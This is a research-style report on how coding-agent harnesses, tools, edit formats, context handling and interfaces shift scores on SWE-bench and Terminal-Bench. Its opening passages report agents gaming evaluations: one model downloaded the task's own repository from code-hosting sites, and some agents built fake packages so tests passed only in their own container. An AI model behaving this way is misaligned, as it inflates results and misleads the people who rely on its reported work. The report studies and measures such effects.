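Some models lose much less when the network is blocked. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of its 642 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Even if all 32 runs had passed only because of what the model found, that would have added just 5 points to its score. With the network blocked, it scored 99.4%.

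Blocking the network can also lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to cheating. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it, so its search tools fail offline. Liu and Han installed the program in advance to avoid this penalty. They also dropped eight tasks whose tests call a public web service. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness blocks all network access except to the model while the agent works, but reopens the network for grading because 32 tasks download something then.

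A few agents that couldn't download a software package built a fake one instead. These runs passed when the grader ran in the agent's own container and failed when it applied the patch to a clean copy. Dan and colleagues report this on only a handful of tasks, so the effect on the score was probably below one point.

Leaving the network open can also make scores depend on when an agent is tested, because websites and packages change. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 relied on outside material that had changed since the benchmark was built, according to the benchmark's revision. The same agent with identical settings could pass such a task early on and fail it months later.

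## Does the design of the tools change the score?

Besides limiting a run, a harness determines which actions the model can take and what it sees after each one. In 2024, purpose-built tools for searching, reading and editing files raised a leading model's pass rate from 11% to 18%. The strongest current models do about as well with a plain shell, but some other models still score more than 20 points lower without their usual tools.

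### Tools built for a language model

Programmers usually work in editors that display the file, mark mistakes and let them jump between search results, rather than editing code with bare shell commands. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that language models also need purpose-built software, but designed differently, because everything a model reads takes up room in its context window.

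Their harness gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands on top of the shell. The search commands listed at most 50 matches and prompted the model to narrow its query if there were more. A file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit introduced a serious syntax error, the harness discarded it, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again.

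On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original SWE-bench, this agent passed 18.0%. An agent with only the shell passed 11.0%. Both had seen a worked example of a solved task. Without the example, the scores were 16.3% and 7.3%. Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the design at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
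| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept, instead of the last five results | 15.0% |

Without the edit command, the agent did no better than with the plain shell, even though it kept its search commands and viewer. GPT-4 Turbo then had to rewrite entire files or use `sed`, a shell program for text substitution that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method showed the model the edited file.

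A badly designed tool could also be worse than no tool at all. The search tool that showed one match at a time worked like the search box in an ordinary editor, and the agent kept asking for the next match until it had seen them all. This could use up its budget or context window before it had fixed anything.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's comparisons, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points on 300 tasks. That makes the 3-point drops unconvincing, but chance is a less likely explanation for the losses from the missing edit command, the one-at-a-time search and the whole-file viewer.

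These results come from a model that often had trouble with the mechanics of editing. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs included at least one edit that the syntax check rejected, and after one rejection the model eventually made a successful edit only 57.2% of the time. Newer models rarely need this much help. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks with only the shell in mini-SWE-agent, about the same as in Claude Code.

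Search tools have also stayed simple. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they examined searches code using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage means.

### A shell or a full set of tools

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could change separately, because comparing two finished harnesses can't show which tool made the difference. They varied the tools, a planning feature and the handling of old conversation, and kept the main loop the same.

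The researchers tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1 under 22 settings. Twenty of these settings combined five ways of handling old conversation with four context window sizes. Of the other two, one removed the planning feature, and the other removed all the file, search and web tools but kept the shell. The researchers ran each of the 176 combinations of model, benchmark and setting once.

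| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that ready-made tools help models that are weak at the shell and can hinder models that are good at it. The Nemotron results fit this conclusion well. Without the tools, the smallest model loses 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, the middle one loses 1.6, which could easily be chance, and the largest gains 3.6.

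Besides writing poor shell commands, the smallest model kept requesting tools it had learned in training, such as a file reader, although the harness no longer offered them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a request, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. A harness that replied "this tool doesn't exist, use the shell" and continued might have saved some of these runs, so part of the loss may come from how this harness handles unknown requests.

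The shell also cut the largest model's average cost per task on SWE-bench Verified from $2.33 to $1.11, because the model packed several operations into one command. The median size of its largest edit on a task was 54 lines with the shell and 18 with the tools. The 3.6-point gain with the shell was statistically significant, but it comes from a single run with each setup. In the study's other settings, eight runs of this model with the full tools, a large context window and some method of handling old conversation scored between 65.0% and 67.4%, with an average of 66.3%. The shell-only run beat all eight, so the lead is probably real but closer to 3 points.

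Mistral-Medium-3.5 is hard to classify as a weak or strong model. It had the highest score of the four on SWE-bench Verified with the full tools, but scored 23 points lower with only the shell. Without the file tools, its lead of almost 3 points over the largest Nemotron model became a deficit of 24.

Most of Mistral's loss came from runs in which it never changed a file, which rose from 1.2% of runs with the full tools to 32.8% with the shell alone. Among runs with an edit, 69% passed with the full tools and 68% with the shell. The runs without an edit may have been on harder tasks, but the figures suggest that Mistral could write a good fix through the shell once it started editing. A continuation prompt might have recovered part of the loss, though Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

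On Terminal-Bench, Mistral scored higher with only the shell than with every tool, but the difference was six tasks out of 89, too few to rule out chance. When it had every tool, Mistral already used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench Verified, so it relied less on the tools that were removed.

The setups also differ in more than which tools they include. The file tools came with their own instructions, blocked edits to files the model hadn't read, and checked Python files for errors after each edit, while shell edits had none of these features. A lower score without the file tools could therefore come from the missing checks, much as GPT-4 Turbo's score fell when SWE-agent stopped rejecting broken edits.

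### Taking tools away from Claude Code

Liu and Han ran a similar test on a stronger model and a commercial product. They gave Claude Opus 5 the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, first unchanged and then with some tools disabled:

| Setting | Tasks passed out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| No shell, one run | 34 |

Every result was within one task of the unchanged runs. The agent without editing tools edited files through the shell. The result for the agent without a shell is more surprising, because that agent could read and change files but couldn't run the tests or a script to reproduce the bug. It wrote about 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a typical task instead of 5,000 to 6,000, so it may have reasoned through what it would otherwise have tested. It may also have recalled some of the published fixes from its training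 data, in which case running tests would matter more on unfamiliar code.

Totals on 45 tasks can hide sizeable effects, but the results on individual tasks support the same conclusion for the shell. The run without a shell got a different result from the three unchanged runs in 4 of 135 task-by-task comparisons, and the unchanged runs differed from one another in 6 of 135. The two runs without editing tools differed from the unchanged runs more often, in 16 and 7 comparisons, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

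### How the model writes an edit

An editing tool turns the model's output into a change to a file. The model can rewrite the whole file, describe the change by line numbers, or quote the old text and supply the new. These methods require different skills, and a model that finds the right fix can still fail to write it in the format the tool accepts.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model separately on each of several edit formats and tested it on five collections of short editing tasks:

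| Edit format | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| All the code written again | 57.1% |
| Standard unified diff, located by line number | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the original code | 37.7% |
| Diff located by the surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Whole functions written again | 57.3% |

The model had the same starting point and the same training tasks each time, so the 24-point gap between full rewriting and the standard diff mostly reflects the format. The program that applied the standard diffs used only line numbers to place each change, so a miscounted line put correct code in the wrong place. Showing the model the line numbers raised the score by only 4.5 points. Locating the change by the surrounding text instead recovered most of the loss, and rewriting whole functions recovered all of it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that complete functions look more like the code in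 a model's training data than scattered lines do.

Quoting the old text can also fail, because the same text may appear more than once in a document. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the formats without a model, using a program to convert 97 edits known to be correct into each format and apply them. The unified diffs reproduced every edit, while search-and-replace failed on 11, always because of repeated text. Line numbers are therefore more precise than quoted text when a program counts the lines, although they are less reliable when a small language model does the counting.

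An ambiguous match is a smaller problem for an agent than for a model that gets one attempt. The tool can report that the passage appears twice, and the model can quote a longer one on the next turn. The failed edit then uses up a turn but doesn't make the agent fail the task, unless it is close to its turn limit.

The largest reported gain from an edit format comes from the blog post *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026). Only the edit tool changed. The new tool labels each line with a short code computed from its content, and the model uses these labels to specify which lines to change instead of reproducing the old text. According to a summary by Septryana (2026), the score of Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, while Grok 4 Fast kept the same accuracy with 61% fewer tokens. Grok Code Fast 1's low score under the old tool must have reflected mostly failed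 edits. The benchmark covered only JavaScript, and the gain will be much smaller for any model that already edits reliably.

Rombaut examined the source code of 13 harnesses and found that most edit files by replacing an exact piece of text. Two of them, Aider and OpenCode, adapt the edit format to the model. Aider has 13 formats, and OpenCode gives some models text replacement and others a tool that applies diffs. Two models on one leaderboard can therefore have different editing tools even if they run in the same harness.

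### A tool for keeping a plan

The planning feature in Fan and colleagues' harness is a tool with which the model writes and updates a list of steps. The harness asks for a plan on the first turn and shows the current version again on every later turn. On SWE-bench Verified it had very different effects on the four models:

| Model | Pass rate without plan | Pass rate with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
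|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain was statistically significant. Without the plan, half of that model's runs ended within five turns, and 68.6% ended before it had edited anything. The plan raised the median length to 40 turns and cut the share of runs without an edit to 27.8%. Among runs with an edit, the pass rate fell from 43% to 35%, presumably because the additional edits were on harder tasks. The plan seems to have helped mainly by reminding the model to keep going.

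For the two highest-scoring models, the plan instead shortened runs. The median fell from 108 to 74 turns for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because the models spent fewer turns checking their work after an edit. The harness allowed 300 turns, so the saved turns barely affected the score. With a limit of 100 turns, more than half of Nemotron-3 550B's runs without a plan would have hit it, and the planning tool could have appeared to make the model much better at fixing bugs.

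### What the model still sees of its earlier work

Because a model retains nothing between calls, what the harness keeps, shortens or throws away is as much a part of the interface as the tools. Fan and colleagues compared five policies:

1. Keep everything, and end the run when the conversation no longer fits in the context window.
2. Replace old tool output, such as the contents of a file, with a short note.
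3. Do the same, but store the original and give the model a tool for retrieving it.
4. Have the model summarise the oldest part of the conversation.
5. Replace old output first, with retrieval available, and summarise only if the conversation is still too long.

The table compares keeping everything with the last, staged policy on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the pass rate without management, then with it:

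| Context window | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral-Medium-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 9.4% → 21.2% | 11.4% → 42.2% | 6.4% → 55.6% | 12.6% → 63.8% |
| 64,000 | 20.8% → 25.8% | 34.0% → 41.8% | 29.4% → 63.4% | 52.8% → 66.0% |
| 96,000 | 24.0% → 24.8% | 39.6% → 43.4% | 51.0% → 66.8% | 66.2% → 68.6% |
| 128,000 | 24.8% → 25.2% | 40.2% → 44.0% | 59.8% → 65.8% | 67.4% → 68.6% |

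At 32,000 tokens, an average of 78.7% of unmanaged runs filled the context window. Most of those runs ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code, so grading the work at that point would have raised scores little. At 128,000 tokens, only 8.7% filled the window. No managed run failed this way at any window size. Averaged over the four models and four forms of management, the gain from management shrank from 35.7 points at the smallest window to 2.7 at the largest. On Terminal-Bench, it shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

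A small context window can make a better model score worse. With a 64,000-token window and no context management, Nemotron-3 550B scored below the 120B model, but it led by more than 21 points under the staged policy. The 550B model tends to take more turns, so it fills the window sooner. Keeping the full history therefore lowers its score, just as a tight turn limit lowers the score of a thorough model.

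Using any of the four forms of management mattered much more than which one was used. Retrieval added no measurable benefit. In 32 matched comparisons, the version with retrieval scored higher 15 times and lower 14 times, and the models never used retrieval in more than half of the settings that offered it. The staged policy was the cheapest of the four in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, because simple replacement often made a summary unnecessary, which avoided another call to the model.

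### Forty-three tasks or seventy-two

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports one of the largest effects of managing old output. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a basic configuration of the harness and 72 with an improved one, a gain of 17 percentage points. It solved 34 tasks only with the improved configuration and five only with the basic one, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

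The basic configuration kept the full conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The improved one began to shorten old tool output once the prompt reached half the window. It left the four newest results intact and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, with a length limit that halved each time a result's age doubled. In one Django task, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It did not use a model to write summaries, and the harness kept the complete record outside the prompt.

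The result depends on the window, which held only 20,480 tokens. Lewis ran the same tasks with larger windows too:

| Context window | Basic configuration | Improved configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the largest window, which hardly any runs filled, the advantage disappeared. The basic configuration solved 59 more tasks with that window than with the smallest one, and better management of the smallest window recovered 29 of those, or about half. The fraction is approximate because Lewis ran the three comparisons one after another, and the harness changed somewhat between them.

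A window of 20,480 tokens is very small by current standards. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone took up about 16,600 tokens, which would leave less than 4,000 for the bug report, the code and the model's work. OpenCode's took up 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. In a window this small, the space lost to a large set of tools could outweigh their convenience. The 17-point gain is relevant to someone running a model on a computer with little memory, but it is little evidence of what would happen with a frontier model whose window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens.

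The improved configuration also sent a message when the model repeated a failing command or kept reading without making an edit, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. Lewis didn't test these two features separately. They produced no extra solutions with the largest context window, so the shortened output probably explains most of the gain with the small one. But a warning about repetition may also help an agent more when its context window is small.

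The effect also appeared with other models and on another benchmark. With the same small window and no retuning, completed tasks rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for a Nemotron model, though the last increase falls just short of statistical significance. On 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks chosen for requiring a lot of reading, Qwen3.6 rose from 31 solved tasks to 72 with a window of 49,152 tokens. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations solved 101 and 99.

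### The connection to the model

A harness communicates with the model through a programming interface, which fixes the format of messages and tool calls. Many companies offer both their own interface and one compatible with OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can connect dozens of models with the same code. Using the shared format can lower scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which a model helps a simulated user. Anthropic's compatible interface supports only some of the features of its native one.

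One likely reason for such gaps is that some interfaces don't let the harness send the model's reasoning back on the next turn. The context then shows that the model opened a file but not why, so the model has to work that out again.

Keeping a model's reasoning in the conversation doesn't always raise the score, however. Liu and Han infer that Claude Code kept the reasoning of GLM-5.3-Flash. Text written by the model added about 58,000 tokens to an average run in Claude Code, compared with 1,700 in mini-SWE-agent. Over two runs, the model passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 38 in mini-SWE-agent, which is not a detectable difference. The two harnesses differ in many other ways, so some other disadvantage of Claude Code could have hidden a benefit from the reasoning.

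Turning reasoning off entirely also had different effects in different harnesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 28 to 18 passes out of 90 in mini-SWE-agent but scored about the same in Claude Code and OpenCode. The drop has a p-value of 0.04 and is the only one of the three comparisons below 0.05, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone tries to explain it.

Even with the right interface, the company that hosts an open-weight model can change the result. Epoch AI tested several models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some hosts cut responses off below their advertised maximum length, and others returned empty replies or refused requests because of heavy traffic. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the low, medium and high levels performed alike. These were single questions, whereas a coding agent may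 call the model a hundred times in one run, so such faults have many more chances to occur. A harness that retries failed calls can recover from some of them.

The interface can also affect a score by changing how much each run costs. Hosts usually charge less for text they recognise as already processed. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same host would have cost $0.08 per run at list prices through a harness called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the host recognised much less of Claude Code's text. If an evaluator limited each run to $1, an average run in pi would finish, but one in Claude Code would stop about halfway through.

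## Does swapping the whole harness change the score?

Moving from Claude Code to OpenCode changes the instructions, the tools, the limits and the handling of old conversation at once. Published estimates of how much such a swap changes a single model's score range from about 1 point to almost 40.

Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on work tasks such as updating a repository or preparing a business report, and gave partial credit for finished parts. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B. Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose harnesses on the bug-fixing tasks of Claw-SWE-Bench and found a gap of 24.3 points with Qwen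 3.6-flash.

Other studies find little difference between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. Their scores differed by at most 8 points, although one harness's reported token use per solved task was about 40 times another's. Arjmandi compared deepagents with the harness from each model's own developer. The developer's harness scored 1.25 points lower with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5.

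| Study | Tasks | Runs of each combination | Gap between best and worst harness for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | no reruns reported | up to 11 and 15 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 general work tasks | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for one |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 bug-fixing tasks | 3 | 10.2, 10.2 and 24.3 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | 1 | 2 and 8 |
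| Arjmandi | 80 coding tasks | 2 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

The measured gaps between harnesses are small, but the true gaps could be larger. Arjmandi's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 10.0 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's harness. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 4.4 points in favour of one harness to 6.9 in favour of the other. The average for Claude also combines a deficit on repository tasks with a lead on contest problems, which offset each other.

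The large differences aren't stable either. An earlier version of Harness-Bench reported a 23.8-point spread across six harnesses, and an earlier version of Claw-SWE-Bench reported 27.4 points across five. Other papers still quote both figures. The current Harness-Bench has more tasks, and the best and worst of its seven harnesses are only 6.6 points apart when averaged over all models.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

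Most of these studies can't show whether switching harnesses changes the results more than rerunning the same one. To measure this, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using each harness as its makers ship it. (Press reports describe an earlier version of the study with five models.) The agents had up to 300 turns and no internet access.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set consists of the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, where a harness seemed most likely to matter. The other has 447 easier tasks, of which the graders could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set. Every model had reruns in at least one harness, and five had them in all three. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each run passed:

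| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

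Each harness scores highest on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, no two harnesses are more than 1.5 points apart. A single run can mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

With only 45 tasks, a failure to find a difference says little about any one model. Liu and Han therefore used the larger set to ask how big a difference the data can rule out. If the whole 90% interval for a difference lies between −5 and +5 points, a true difference beyond 5 points in either direction is unlikely. These are the differences, in points, with their 90% intervals:

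| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

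Eight of the twelve intervals lie within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code has dozens of tools and mini-SWE-agent has only a shell. Liu and Han planned to test for differences of 10 points and tightened the margin to 5 after running the larger set. This made their conclusion harder to reach, so it doesn't raise the suspicion that a late change of margin usually would.

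On the hard tasks, the median flip rate (the share of outcomes that changed) was 13% between two runs of the same harness, 13% between two harnesses with the same model, and 26% between two models in the same harness. So swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, while swapping the model changed about twice as many.

Median flip rates can miss small differences, though. A harness that reliably solved one extra task out of 45 would gain 2 points without visibly changing the median flip rate. Two further checks make the comparison more convincing. A harness suited to particular tasks should have an advantage on the same ones in a rerun. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in only five of them, about what chance would produce. The sets of files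 that agents edited also overlapped almost as much after a harness swap as after a rerun. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs of one harness scored 0.80, two harnesses 0.79 and two models 0.74.

Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals rule out differences between harnesses above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the best score in the first run and the worst in the second.

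There are exceptions in both directions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, at least partly because OpenCode doesn't continue responses that hit the output cap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This was the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, so part of it is probably luck, and on the larger set OpenCode led by under 2 points. But a statistical test on the larger set gives clear evidence that OpenCode's standing relative to the other harnesses depends on the model.

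All three harnesses are mature and widely used. The study is good evidence that choosing among such harnesses usually matters little on tasks like these. It doesn't show what happens with a newly written harness, or with a model that a harness handles badly.

### How a 0.3% share can hide a 7.5-point gap

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task accounts for 32% of the variation in whether a run passes or fails, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Another 0.4% comes from harness effects that differ between models.

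These shares make the harness look irrelevant, but the pass rates don't:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Inkling scores 5.8 points lower in pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). For the two stronger models, the largest gap between harnesses is 1.7 points.

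The shares are small because variance uses squared distances, and a single run can only score 0 or 100. Suppose two harnesses have the same number of runs, their pass rates differ by *d*, and their average pass rate is *p*. The harness then accounts for this share of the variance:

(*d*/2)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If agents pass 50% of tasks with one harness and 60% with the other, the harness accounts for 0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45), or about 1%, of the variance in pass/fail outcomes, even though most evaluators would consider a 10-point gain very large. Because variance is based on squared differences, the model's share is about nine times the harness's, although its typical effect in points is only about three times as large.

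Averaging over models shrinks the share further because the calculation gives all three equal weight. Inkling's harness effect is substantial, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have almost none. The shares correctly describe these nine combinations as a group, but someone who plans to run Inkling needs the bottom row of the table instead.

The remaining 65% of the variance includes both randomness and differences in how well each harness suits each task. Each combination attempted each task once, so a good fit can't be distinguished from a lucky run. Liu and Han cite a study by Srinivasan in which the choice of agent explains less than 3% of the variance on average, while the fit between agent and task explains 7 to 23%.

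### Commercial products against simple loops

In February 2026, METR tested whether companies' coding products, which they put a lot of work into, beat the two harnesses it normally uses for its time-horizon measurements. One of these, ReAct, is a plain loop of model calls and actions. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5.

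To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizon for each harness. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but chance could easily produce a difference like this.

The products may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for a user who checks in now and then. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by reporting to a user and offering to save the changes, though no user was there. METR thinks that prompts against giving up early could help both products moderately. It also compared each product with the harness that seemed stronger for its model, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. On the other hand, METR looked for technical faults specifically in tasks where the products did much worse,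 which could only help the products.

GPT-5's score appears to depend much more on the harness on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports leaderboard scores for the model from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex. This is consistent with METR's result, because Codex could beat mini-SWE-agent and still be no better than Triframe. The leaderboard entries were also submitted separately, so settings other than the harness may differ.

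### Do single runs explain the large gaps?

Chance could explain most of the score differences in Vats and Golev's study. Each task is worth 2 points, and the interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points.

Random variation is also a bigger problem when a study reports the best and worst of many harnesses. If the scores of two equally good harnesses each vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, they will differ by about 2.3 points on average. With seven such harnesses, the average gap between the best and worst will be about 5.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns would imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points for 274 tasks, though partial credit may make Harness-Bench scores steadier. The smaller gaps that Yao and colleagues report, which start at 5.0 points, may therefore be mostly due to chance.

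But chance can't explain everything in Harness-Bench. Nanobot, a deliberately small harness, has the lowest score with six of the ten models. If all seven harnesses were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of them would come last with six or more models.

The largest gaps in the other studies are also unlikely to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of every combination, so their 24.3-point gap on 350 tasks is certainly real, and the 10-point gaps for their other two models almost certainly are. Epoch AI reports no reruns for its 11- and 15-point gaps, but chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large on about 500 tasks, even if these were the largest of several comparisons.

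The gap between the best and worst harness depends heavily on which harnesses a study includes. The lowest scores in Claw-SWE-Bench belong to GenericAgent and to a harness that an automatic method developed from it. Without these two, the gap falls from 24.3 to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, and from 10.2 to 4.4 and 5.6 points for the other models. Similarly, without Nanobot and Goose, the two lowest on average in Harness-Bench, the gap there is at most 5.2 points for eight of the ten models. Leaving out the lowest-scoring harnesses will always shrink the gap, but the remaining results look a lot like Liu and Han's, with small differences among good harnesses and a few model-harness pairings that stand out.

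### Harnesses that don't fit the benchmark or the model

Liu and Han suspect that these studies partly measure how well someone connected each harness to the benchmark. The clearest case is OpenClaw, which scored much higher with a better adapter. Zheng and colleagues have since confirmed that increase over three runs (from 19.3% to 71.2%). However, every harness in their main comparison had a full adapter, so a missing adapter can't explain the 24.3-point difference.

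Smaller faults turn up in nearly every careful study. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. In Dan and colleagues' study, two harnesses made agents use a different version of a program than the grader did, which spoiled 13 of the 5,778 runs. None of the 13 were Inkling runs in pi, so this fault doesn't explain Inkling's low score there. Liu and Han found that OpenCode with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks without its search program, but there were only five hard tasks.

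A harness can suit a model badly even when the connection between them works. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, plus Claude Code and Codex with their own developers' models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 in OpenHands and only 19 in pi, a gap of 27 percentage points. Each combination had only one scored run, but a gap of 17 tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The p-value would be about 0.03 even if the two runs had no passing tasks in common, and far lower with a normal amount of overlap.

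They traced many failures to the way a harness reacts when something goes wrong:

- In pi, shell commands have no default time limit. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs got stuck in a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, and pi was its best harness on these tasks.
- OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly requested an edit without supplying the new text.
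- Pi ends the run when a response hits the output cap. The harness openJiuwen asks the model to continue, which it did in 100 runs, and 48 of those went on to earn at least some credit.

These are properties of the harness, not errors in the benchmark, and they lower one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all. Qwen3.8-27B's 39.2-point gap in Harness-Bench seems to have this kind of cause, because it comes almost entirely from Goose and Nanobot. The model's scores in the other five harnesses are within 6.8 points of one another. Yao and colleagues link its failures to the tools it chose and to work it left unfinished after getting past an error.

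### Are only weak models sensitive?

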